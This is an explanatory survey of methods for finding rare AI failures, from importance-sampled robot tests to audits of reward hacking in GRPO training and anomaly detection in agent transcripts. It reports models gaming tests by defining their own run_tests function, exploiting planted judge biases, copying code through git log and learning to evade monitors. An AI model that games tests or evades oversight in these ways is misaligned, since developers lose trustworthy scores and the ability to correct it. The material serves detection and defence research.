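Importance sampling assigns a weight to the tests people run but makes no use of predictions for the cases they leave out. *Active statistical inference* uses both. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start with a large set of unlabelled items and a model that predicts their labels. Their estimate of the average label is

(1/N) Σ [ŷᵢ + (zᵢ / πᵢ) × (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)]

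N is the number of items, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for item i and yᵢ is the true label. πᵢ is the probability that a person labels the item, and zᵢ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The first term averages the model's predictions, and the second uses the human labels to correct their errors. Because zᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, the correction is right on average however bad the model is, provided every item has some chance of being labelled.

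The best rule makes πᵢ, the chance of drawing item i, proportional to the expected size of the model's error on that item. People can't know this size in advance, so Zrnic and Candès either train a second model to predict the error or use the first model's uncertainty. With two classes, their uncertainty score is twice the probability of the less likely class. This score ranks items in the same order as uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling takes the items at the top of the list, while Zrnic and Candès draw items at random and give those with higher scores a greater chance.

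They then mix the rule with uniform sampling:

π = (1 − τ) × π(from predicted error) + τ × (budget / N)

τ sets the uniform share, and the default is 0.5 when people collect labels one at a time. The uniform share limits how much a model's confident mistakes can distort the estimated fault rate. Suppose a model gives a faulty episode a score of 0, and the rule gives that episode a 2% chance of inspection. If a reviewer draws it, the correction adds 1/0.02 = 50 to the estimated number of faults. In a set of 10,000 episodes, that raises the estimated fault rate by half a percentage point. At a 0.1% chance of inspection, it would raise the rate by 10 points.

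The table shows how many labels the method saved at equal precision, compared first with random labels alone and then with random labels combined with the same model's predictions. The second comparison isolates the benefit of choosing what to label.

| What the researchers estimated | Saving against random labels alone | Saving against random labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's political messaging | Over 85% | About 25% |
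| Approval of Donald Trump's political messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Relationship between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | 20–25% |

Most of the saving in labels usually came from the predictions. Judging from the figures for Biden's approval, 100 random labels are equivalent to about 20 random labels with predictions, or about 15 chosen labels with predictions. In the income example, however, choosing which labels to collect more than halved the number needed.

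The method can also do worse than uniform sampling, as it did when Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten answers. Updating the model after every 100 new answers fixed the problem and saved 30–35% of the labels compared with uniform sampling. Li, Zrnic and Candès found similar problems in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) when they used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose texts for people to label, because GPT-4o was often overconfident. Their solution estimates how reliable the uncertainty scores are and moves the sampling rule closer to uniform when the scores are unreliable. Across three text tasks, the adjusted rule was essentially never worse than uniform sampling and sometimes much better.

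*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) presents a method that learns from data how best to set an item's chance of selection based on its uncertainty, instead of assuming that twice the uncertainty should mean twice the chance. When the method was used on chest X-rays to compare how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below age 40, each expert label was worth nearly three random ones.

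### A robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to test Go2, a simulated four-legged robot, on uneven ground. Its original policy failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 episodes. Uniform testing would need about 2,800 episodes to find one failure and 280,000 to find a hundred.

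As the robot walks, the test program chooses the next bump from 10,000 possibilities that differ in position, width and height. A risk model, trained on the outcomes of earlier episodes, scores each one. The sampling distribution mixes these scores with a uniform share:

Q(s) = 0.99 × score(s) / (sum of all scores) + 0.01 / 10,000

The program uses this mixture only when the highest score exceeds 0.3, and otherwise samples uniformly. The 1% uniform share caps each choice's weight at 100. But an episode's weight is the product of the weights at every step, so two choices with a weight of 100 could give it a weight of 10,000. To limit this, the program can return to uniform sampling when the accumulated weight becomes extreme.

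He and colleagues ran about 120,000 episodes with the original policy and as many with an improved system. Uniform testing would have found about 43 failures of the original policy. The biased tests found at least 681, the number of failures that the improved system turned into successes. The improved system also failed in 335 episodes where the original had succeeded. After weighting, its failure rate was 1.47 in 10,000, 59% lower than the original policy's.

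The same risk model was used to guide the robot's training, to decide when the improved policy should take over from the original, and to choose the tests. If it underrates the risk of some kind of terrain, the robot probably gets little training and few tests there. The share of tests sampled uniformly keeps the estimate unbiased, but as with the hidden group above, a particular set of tests could easily miss those failures.

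Uneven weights are a bigger problem when there are few tests. He and colleagues also ran 50 trials with a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2–16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3–6.6%). The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, was only 12.44, so the 50 trials were equivalent to roughly 12 equally weighted ones.

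### Rare failures of language models

Rare failures matter more as the number of users grows. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure will happen many times.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, estimated how often language models fail at simple maths problems, using templates with changeable names and numbers. The failures clustered strongly. On one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers started with uniform sampling and repeatedly moved the distribution towards values that had produced failures. They then mixed the result with the original distribution and weighted the failures. In the best case, this method matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer model runs.

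Uesato and colleagues had rejected this approach for their agents because it requires some failures of the final model as a starting point. The maths failures were common enough for this, at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. For rarer failures, testers would still need a weaker model or some other source of examples.

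A deliberately weakened model can provide examples of rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Mixing the two models ensures that every answer the original could write has some chance of appearing. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid a second model by sampling from the original and repeatedly shifting the sampling effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure.

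Predicting which tasks an agent will fail is different from predicting which attempts at the same task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that standard evaluations can fail to separate the two. Suppose an agent fails 90% of its attempts at one task and 10% at another, with equal numbers of attempts at each. A predictor that gives every attempt at the harder task the same high score, and every attempt at the easier task the same low score, will rank a random failure above a random success 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Such a predictor could help developers choose which tasks to test, but not which of twenty transcripts from one task to read, because it gives them all the same score.

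## Reward hacking in language-model training: advantage and reward as guides to the logs

Developers use a failure predictor to find failures that training has made rare. Reward hacking instead becomes more common during training, because each hack that earns a high reward makes the next one more likely. Developers who read the logs of a training run therefore want to find a hack before it spreads. Two numbers that the training program already records for every output, its reward and its advantage, might help them do so.

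### How group-based training computes an advantage

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and a program or a reward model scores each one. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, give the advantage of output i as

(rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

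with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The group's mean replaces the value function as the baseline. Every word of an output gets the same advantage, and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose a model writes 16 programs for one coding problem. A program earns 0.5 if it compiles and another 3.0 if it passes the tests. One of the 16 games the tests and scores 3.5, while the other 15 compile but fail, and score 0.5. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73, so the hack has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. If k programs score 3.5, each of them has an advantage of √((16 − k)/k):

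| Programs that game the test | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each other program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none left |

(Some software divides by 15 instead of 16 when it calculates the standard deviation. This changes 3.87 to 3.75 and 0.26 to 0.25 but leaves the order the same.)

A hack therefore has its highest advantage when only one output in the group uses it, and zero advantage when every output does. Using the absolute value of the advantage is worse, because when 15 of the 16 programs use a hack, the one that doesn't has the largest absolute advantage.

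A learned value function's prediction error on hacks shrinks in much the same way. While the hack is rare, an accurate value function predicts a reward of about 0.7 for this prompt, and a hack's reward exceeds that by 2.8. Once 15 of 16 outputs are hacks, it predicts about 3.3, and a hack's reward exceeds that by only 0.2. The robot's rug episodes in the first section became unsurprising for the same reason.

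### Honest successes get the same numbers

A program that legitimately solves a hard problem when no others do also scores 3.5 and has an advantage of 3.9. The formula can't distinguish it from the hack, because the score and the advantage both come from the same faulty test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), makes the same point about mathematics, where a flawed scoring method can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

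How well reward and advantage work as guides depends on how far the hack has spread. Suppose a stretch of training produces 10,000 programs, 16 for each of 625 problems, and people can read 200 of them. Honest programs pass the tests 2,000 times, and in 100 of those cases no other program in the group passes. Early on, there are also 100 hacks, each the only success in its group. Later there are 4,800 hacks, which fill every place in 300 groups. The table shows how many hacks the 200 programs would contain on average:

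| Selection rule | Early: 100 hacks | Late: 4,800 hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 96 |
| Highest reward, with ties broken at random | 10 | 141 |
| Highest advantage | 100 | 0 |

Sorting the logs by advantage gives a lift of 50 early but doesn't help find the hack late, when reading logs at random would reveal it almost at once. Sorting by reward helps a little at both stages, but programs that pass all get the same reward, so it can't rank them. These cases are extreme, because a real hack usually appears in groups that also contain honest successes and failures.

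The fading of a hack's advantage matters less if developers keep the original values. The training program computes an output's advantage once, when it trains on the output, and can store it in the log. Ranking the whole log by stored advantage would still bring up the first hacks long after the hack had become routine. It would also bring up every legitimate solution that was the first in its group to succeed, and a long run may contain thousands of these. Reviewers could narrow down the results by looking for the same trick in answers to unrelated problems.

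### Audits of groups with few successes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested a rule close to ranking by advantage. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on programming problems from LeetCode, using an environment from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). The environment has a loophole. If the model's answer defines a function called run_tests, the grader runs that function instead of the problem's own tests. An answer that passes gets a reward of 3.5 and one that fails gets 0.5, as in the example above.

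Each audit ran the problem's real tests on an output that had passed, and the budget covered a third of the passing outputs. The targeted rule started with the groups that had the fewest passing outputs. A pass has a higher advantage when fewer others in its group pass, so this is nearly the same as auditing the passes with the highest advantage first. The comparison rule audited groups in random order. All runs lasted 40 steps and started from a checkpoint where 24% of outputs were hacks.

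In the first five steps, when the runs were still similar, 55–63% of the targeted audits caught a hack, compared with 44–46% of the random ones. The random audits also skipped failed outputs, so they already used reward as a guide. That alone made them a little under twice as likely to catch a hack as reading any output at random. Targeting groups with few passes raised this to about 2.4 times as likely.

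The effect on training was far larger. Li and colleagues gave each caught hack a reward of −2.5, which is as far below the failing score as 3.5 is above it. These are the hacking rates in the last ten steps, over three runs for each kind of audit and one run without audits:

| Which passing outputs the program audited | Outputs that were hacks |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single outputs at random | 46–56% |
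| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

The targeted rule also used about half as many audits as random groups did, because the audit budget was a share of passing outputs and fewer outputs passed once hacking stopped.

A hit rate 1.3 times as high seems too small an improvement to explain all of this difference. The rest probably comes from how each audit changes the next update. When an audit catches the only hack in a group, that hack's advantage goes from 3.9 to −3.9. When audits catch all 15 hacks in a group of 16, each hack's advantage goes only from 0.26 to −0.26. Under random audits of single outputs, hacks still earned an average reward of about 1.5 with a third of them caught, compared with 0.5 for failing honestly. Reviewers who only want to find hacks would benefit from the higher hit rate but not from the larger effect on training.

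In other runs, advantage became a weaker guide to where the hacks were. When a caught hack got the ordinary failing score of 0.5, an audited group made up of hacks and failures had 16 equal rewards and so had no effect on training. Hacking kept growing in the unaudited groups, and the hacking rate ended at 46% with targeted audits and 42% with random ones, with one run of each. By then over 80% of hacks were in groups where at least 12 of the 16 outputs passed, up from about half, and the eight groups with the fewest passes no longer held more hacks than eight random groups. Even with the heavier penalty, the targeted rule failed in both runs where only a tenth of passing outputs could be audited, though a fifth was enough.

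A person reading the code might have noticed cases that these audits did not count. The audit program recorded an output as correct if it passed the real tests, even if it also defined its own. In the runs with random group audits, 84–95% of late outputs defined their own tests, but 36–52% counted as hacks. On the easiest third of a separate set of problems, 99% of these models' outputs defined their own tests, but 2% counted as hacks because the rest of the code was usually correct.

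Li and colleagues also found that the weights used to estimate failure rates can be harmful in training. In their second task, Countdown-Code, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can cheat by changing the target. When they audited a random 28% of passing outputs and weighted each caught hack to make up for the ones they missed, the penalty reward fell from −0.8 to −5.9. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar reweighting of random audits. Li and colleagues' weighted audits and the targeted rule both suppressed hacking, but in three pairs of runs, models trained with the weighted audits solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with the targeted rule. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the corrections. Auditing every passing output, which has the same average effect without the randomness, came within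 about two points of the targeted rule.

These tests cover a narrow case. The models were small, hacking was already common when the audits began, and the auditor was a program that could recognise the hack with certainty.

### Audits chosen by other signals

The ideal signal might be the error in the advantage. Wang, Lu and colleagues studied training on maths problems without known answers, where the program treats the most common answer in each group as correct. They measure how much the true answer would change the advantages:

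√Σ(Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²

Aᵢ is output i's advantage under the true answer, and Ãᵢ is its advantage when the most common answer is assumed to be correct. If the most common answer is right, the gap is zero and the model would learn nothing new from a label. If 10 of 16 outputs agree on a wrong answer and 2 give the right one, the two correct outputs each get an advantage of −1.3 instead of 2.6, and the gap for the whole group is 6.9.

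Labelling the problems with the largest gaps improved three models more than labelling random ones did. But calculating the gap requires the true answer, so it can't be used to choose what to label in practice. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore train two small classifiers to predict the gap from features such as the model's internal activations and the lengths of its answers. With labels for 20% of the problems, this method did better than training on the most common answers alone. Li and colleagues tried the true gap on Countdown-Code as an idealised comparison. Using it to choose audits stopped the hacking with 648 audits, compared with 1,403 for the targeted rule, in one run of each. The difference suggests how much is lost by using the advantage without knowing whether the output deserved it.

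Disagreement between reward models can be used to select outputs for audit even when the true answer is unknown. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) audited outputs that the reward model used for training scored much higher than a second reward model from a different family did, with larger reward models as the auditor. Per audit, this targeting improved the trained model about as much as random selection. The researchers had set the threshold to select 5% of outputs, but the two reward models disagreed more as training went on, and the threshold ended up selecting 8.2%. A human team with a fixed number of hours would need to audit the 200 outputs with the largest score gaps instead of everything above a threshold.

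Models can also learn to evade a monitor when training penalises the behaviour it flags, so a signal that works on finished logs may work less well when used during training.

No published trial appears to have compared human audits of outputs chosen by advantage or value error with human audits of outputs chosen at random. The experiments above are the nearest substitutes, and in each one a program or a model checked the outputs for a fault the researchers had defined beforehand. People are slower, but they might also notice a hack nobody had defined. It has not been tested whether a list ranked by advantage would help them do that.

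### Advantage as a brake on training

Training can also use advantage to discourage hacks without anyone reading the outputs. At each token position, Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF estimates how much better the model's most likely token would be than the one the model wrote. If the difference is very large, the update makes the most likely token less probable. The idea is that one word should rarely make a piece of writing dramatically better, so if a word seems to do so, its high score probably reflects a flaw in the reward.

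In a small test with the language model GPT-2, the reward measured how positive a text was, on a scale from about −0.5 to 0.5, but any text containing "Nietzsche" got a reward of 1.0. After ordinary training, 85% of texts contained the name. With the new method, 26% did, and the texts were about equally positive, but training took roughly 1.5 to 2.4 times as long. A developer could also use the same estimates to show reviewers suspicious words, though the experiment didn't include this.

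*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how far the reward model's weights would have to shift before an output's advantage changed sign. The method uses this estimate only to adjust training, but an output with a high advantage that a tiny shift would make negative also seems like a good candidate for human inspection.

### Planted judge biases: CHERRL

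Replacing the tests is easy to recognise once someone reads the code, but hacks that exploit a judge's preferences are harder to spot because each output may look reasonable. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment called CHERRL for studying these hacks. A language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, and a second judge adds 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature. The model in training receives only the total score, but the researchers record both parts, so they can tell when the score rises without the answers getting better.

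The researchers planted four biases, one at a time: certain words, a kindly closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and on HealthBench, a set of health questions. Six of the eight combinations of bias and task set led to reward hacking. The kindly closing on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench did not, perhaps because those features are rare in answers to such tasks, so the model seldom produced them.

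The researchers dated the start of each hack to the first step at which the average bonus reached a threshold and the feature appeared in a large enough share of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result as the reference onset. The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Biases tended to take hold sooner when their features were already associated with good answers early in training. In VerInstruct, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and that hack began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and that hack began at step 478.

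People can recognise these hacks if they know what to look for. Five of the researchers read 120 answers from four runs without seeing the scores or training steps, and rated the target feature as absent, weak or dominant. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least three agreed on each of the rest. However, they had been told which feature to look for, and a reviewer of a new run would not know this.

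### An agent that compares early and late outputs

Wang, Hao and colleagues then built an AI agent to find the onsets from the logs. It could see each prompt, answer, training step and total score, as well as the judging criteria, but not the separate bonus. It could read answers, run statistics and write its own analysis programs. It usually worked like this:

1. Compare answers from early and late in training, and look for a habit that has appeared.
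2. Measure how common the habit is at several steps in between.
3. Narrow the search to the interval where it becomes common.
4. Read high-reward answers from that interval to check whether the habit is earning the reward.
5. Report the step and the evidence, or report nothing if no explanation holds up.

For comparison, two simpler monitors each read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. They also saw the model's reasoning, but judged each step separately and had no tools or memory. One of them saw the scores as well. The table shows the agent's results with Qwen3.5-plus, the better of the two models that the researchers used to run it:

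| Task and planted bias | Reference onset (range) | Agent | Monitor | Monitor with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| VerInstruct, fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 | 290 |
| HealthBench, kindly closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed | missed |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed | missed |
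| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed | missed |

The agent missed none of the six runs. Four of its estimates fell within the reference range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. Both monitors missed all three HealthBench runs, and seeing the scores made a monitor's estimates for the other runs slightly worse. This comparison doesn't test using the score to choose which answers to read, because both monitors read answers from the same evenly spaced steps.

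The monitors may have failed mainly because they didn't compare answers across training, rather than because they read too few. One HealthBench hack was to end with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more questions. This seems harmless in a single answer, and looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the model rarely wrote it 50 steps earlier and now writes it constantly.

The comparison doesn't show how much the choice of answers contributed, because the agent also had tools and a memory, and it processed about 1.7 million tokens per run, compared with 0.1 million for each monitor. General-purpose coding agents, which could search the logs and write programs but didn't have the special tools, also found all six hacks. Their estimates of when the hacks began were less accurate, and one was 302 steps too early. Being able to search the whole log therefore seems to have been enough to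 find these hacks, while the special procedure helped to date them.

The inspector was always an AI, so the results don't show how well people would do with the same procedure. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested the detectors only on the six runs with hacking. Testing them on the two runs without hacking would have given some idea of how often the agent raises false alarms.

Comparing only the beginning and end of a run is enough to notice a new habit but not to tell when it began. During development, one version of the agent compared only those two points and put an onset at step 631 instead of 116. People could narrow the interval with fairly little reading. Suppose a hack begins somewhere in a run of 640 steps and soon appears in at least 30% of answers. Reviewers who read ten answers from the midpoint have a 97% chance of seeing the hack if it has already reached that level. They can then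 repeat the check in the half where it must have started. Six rounds, or 60 answers, narrow the start to a range of 10 steps. This works only if someone has already identified the habit and the model doesn't abandon it during the run. If the habit is a particular phrase, a text search would be quicker.

### Signs of a hack before it becomes common

Neither advantage nor a comparison of checkpoints can reveal a hack that the model has not yet produced. The number of early hacks doesn't reliably predict later hacking either. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which half of the outputs are hacks, and reports that a model with a higher hacking rate at the start doesn't necessarily reach onset sooner. The same starting model can also reach onset at very different times when the training set-up changes.

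EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tried to measure how likely an exploit is while it is still too rare to count. It used coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and the model gpt-oss-20b. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits with the reasoning left out, then let the copy write reasoning of its own for the same problems.
2. Give the first few words of that reasoning to the original model and let it continue. It now produces exploits much more often.
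3. Use importance sampling, as in the previous section, to estimate how often the original model would produce exploits without the borrowed openings.

The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while about 10,000 ordinary attempts gave a rate of roughly 3 in 10,000. The estimates came close to the measured rates only later in training, when exploits were common enough to count directly.

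The trend in each estimate was more useful than its level. EleutherAI used the early rise in each estimate to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually exceed 10% of outputs. With only the first few checkpoints, this method ranked a kind that later emerged above one that didn't 90% of the time, and with slightly more training data it always did. Predictions based on openings written by an unrelated language model were no better than chance.

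The prediction task was easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges. It had 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mainly had to distinguish those models from one that had. The models also learned by copying examples rather than by reinforcement learning, in which an exploit becomes more common because it earns reward.

The reason for the low estimates also explains why searching logs for words such as "cheat" or "bypass" would have missed most exploits early in training, when finding them was most useful. Of the 56 exploits that EleutherAI collected at step 15, 62.5% had no such word in the reasoning. The model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that exploited the loophole. By step 44, only 17% of 192 exploits lacked these words.

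## Unusual agent transcripts: anomaly detection for human reviewers

Reward and advantage can point to a fault only if the fault changes the score. A transcript also records the commands an agent ran, the files it opened and what happened next, and reviewers can look for anything unusual in that record. Anomaly detection automates this search by fitting a statistical model to a large set of items, scoring each item by how far it departs from the model, and showing people the items that depart most. This method needs no rewards, correct answers or labelled faults.

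A common score is

−log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to item x. The formula looks like the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), but the two can disagree. The loss is high when a model predicts an outcome badly, however ordinary the situation. The anomaly score is high when the item itself is rare, even if the agent's value function predicted the outcome perfectly. The cleaning robot's broken vase, which produces no TD error, may therefore stand out if the record includes the positions of objects.

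Rare items often turn out to be harmless. *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) defines an anomaly as an item produced by a different process from the normal ones, such as an intruder using someone else's account. An outlier is any item to which the statistical model assigns a low probability. *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a computer's password file, which looks anomalous because programs use it differently from other files. A security analyst knows why and has no interest in it. An intruder who imitates normal users, however, may produce no outliers. Das and colleagues see no statistical solution to this, so the designer has to find features that the intruder can't easily imitate.

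### Re-ranking the list after each verdict

Active Anomaly Discovery (AAD), the method of Das and colleagues, uses reviewers' verdicts to bring the list closer to what they are looking for. It starts with a detector called Loda, which combines a few randomly chosen features of each item into one number and makes a histogram of that number across all items. Loda repeats this with many random combinations. An item's score is its average surprise:

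(1/M) Σ −log fₘ(x)

M is the number of histograms, and fₘ(x) is how common values like this item's are in histogram m. Loda gives every histogram the same weight, but AAD adjusts the weights as follows:

1. Show a person the highest-ranked item that nobody has checked yet.
2. Record whether the person calls it an anomaly or normal.
3. Choose new weights that keep confirmed anomalies in the top 3% of the list and push items marked normal below it, without moving far from equal weights.
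4. Rank everything again and repeat until the inspection budget runs out.

Suppose the robot's detector has only two histograms, one for how long an episode lasted and one for how many objects moved. The reviewer checks the first episode in this table and marks it normal, and the weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.7:

| Episode | Surprise from duration | Surprise from objects moved | Score before the verdict | Score after |
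|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits 40 minutes for a lift | 7 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Waits 30 minutes for a meeting to end | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Knocks over a vase | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary cleaning | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

One verdict moves the vase from third place to first. It also moves the other long wait down the ranking, although the reviewer never saw it. AAD can therefore learn from verdicts before anyone has found an anomaly.

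Das and colleagues tested AAD on eight labelled datasets, treating one or more rare classes as the anomalies. These made up 0.9% to 7% of each dataset. With a budget of 60 or 100 items, AAD found more anomalies on every dataset than the same detector without feedback. The tests didn't include random sampling, but a hundred random items would be expected to contain about one anomaly in the forest dataset and seven in Shuttle, where anomalies were most common. On Shuttle, even without feedback, nearly all the top-ranked items were anomalies, a lift of about 14 over random sampling.

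*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, a second paper by Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), applied AAD to isolation forest, a detector that repeatedly splits the data at random thresholds. Unusual items end up alone after fewer splits. Feedback never reduced the number of anomalies found and sometimes doubled it. Siddiqui and colleagues got similar gains with a simpler way of updating the weights. On a harder collection of datasets, where 1% of items were anomalies, feedback helped in five of six groups. In the sixth, AAD and one version of the simpler method each found fewer anomalies than the unadjusted list, by less than one on average. The simpler method also reduced the time needed to find malicious activity in computer logs from a staged attack.

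In all these benchmark tests, the verdicts came from a program that was always right. People reading long transcripts would make mistakes, and each mistake would also change the ranking of similar items. The tests also count every anomaly found, including repeats of the same kind. Das and colleagues warn that setting one of AAD's parameters too high keeps the search where it has already found anomalies. Reviewers who want to see one example of each kind of fault may do better with rare-category detection, a related method with that goal.

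Astronomers use AAD to search for unusual objects. *SNAD* (2026) describes a project whose software includes AAD, and notes that what counts as an anomaly depends on the expert and the task. In the version that *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019) describes, the weights change only when the expert rejects a candidate.

### When a fault is too common to be an outlier

Anomaly detectors assume that faults are rare, but a successful reward hack spreads. Suppose the model wrote a certain hack in 0.1% of its outputs before reinforcement learning began. The table shows the hack's surprise in bits, first compared with the current outputs and then compared with the outputs from before training:

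| Share of current outputs with the hack | Surprise among current outputs | Surprise among the original outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 10.0 |

A detector fitted to the latest outputs would rank the hack lower and lower as it spread. Once half of the outputs contained it, the hack would be no more unusual than an honest answer. A detector fitted to the original outputs would keep ranking it highly. The choice of reference outputs therefore matters at least as much as the choice of detector. Neither set of outputs helps if the fault was already common before training.

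Rarity and prediction error don't always go together. A hack that appears in only 1 of 10,000 episodes, but always on the same easily recognised task, could produce little error in the value function's predictions. The randomly locked door keeps producing prediction errors even though it isn't rare.

### Mapping agents' actions with Hodoscope

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compare groups of agents instead of looking for actions that are rare overall. The groups can be different models on the same benchmark, or one model under different conditions. Their tool, Hodoscope, assumes that misbehaviour is often more common in one group than in the others. It works in five steps:

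1. Split every transcript into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. Have a language model summarise each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason.
3. Turn each summary into an embedding, which in the main tests is a list of 3,072 numbers, and flatten the embeddings into a two-dimensional map where similar actions are close together.
4. Measure how densely each group's actions cover every part of the map, and colour the places where one group has more than the others.
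5. Let a person click on points in the coloured areas and read the original actions.

The summaries leave out names of files, libraries and functions. A command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". If the summaries included these names, the map might group actions by project instead of by what the agent was trying to do.

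For group g, the difference in density at point p of the map is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − average of f(p) over the other groups

where f measures how concentrated a group's actions are around that point. The following example replaces densities with the share of each model's actions that fall in a region:

| Region of the map | Model A | Model B | Model C | Difference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading source files | 30% | 34% | 26% | 0 |
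| Browsing the project's history | 17% | 1% | 1% | +16 points |
| Editing the tests | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Browsing the history stands out even though it makes up 17% of model A's actions. Editing the tests could be just as serious, but the map doesn't highlight it because all three models do it equally often. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that a fault in a single transcript may be too small to form a visible cluster. Reviewers can sometimes avoid the first problem by adding a different kind of group to the comparison, such as an older model or a task where editing the tests would bring no benefit.

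Hodoscope can also rank actions for people who don't want to explore a map. It starts with the action in the most distinctive place on the map, then repeatedly adds the remaining action with the highest score. An action's score is its weight, which is higher in more distinctive places, multiplied by its distance from the nearest action already on the list. This prevents one large cluster from filling the top of the list.

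### Answers in a repository's history

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes the code from a software library and asks an agent to write it again. Its designers had left the project's history in place, so an agent could run a command called git log, find an earlier version and copy the original code. When Zhong and colleagues compared the models on this benchmark, they saw a cluster of such commands that was distinctive of MiniMax-M2.5. They reported the problem, and the benchmark's maintainers removed the history and tested the models again:

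| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 libraries. MiniMax-M2.5's score would then have dropped by five libraries, and each other model's by two. A drop of two could be partly chance for any single model, but all five models' scores fell. MiniMax-M2.5 also took almost four times as long without the history, as one would expect if it had been copying.

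Two further tests used exploits that people had already reported. In SWE-bench, agents fix real software problems, and an outdated set-up had let the model iQuest-Coder-V1 see future fixes in the project's history. Hodoscope showed a cluster of git log commands that made up only 2% of the model's actions. In ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass the tests only by cheating, Hodoscope separated several ways of cheating, including changing the tests and adding special cases to the code. Both results are weaker evidence than the Commit0 discovery, since Zhong and Raghunathan had helped to create ImpossibleBench and knew what its exploits looked like.

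An AI judge initially missed the SWE-bench exploit. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of iQuest's git log commands and asked whether anything was suspicious, it called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem immediately after they described the known exploit. This was a single example, and a person seeing that command alone might well have agreed with the judge's first answer. The cluster gives a reviewer a reason to ask why one model runs the command so much more often than others.

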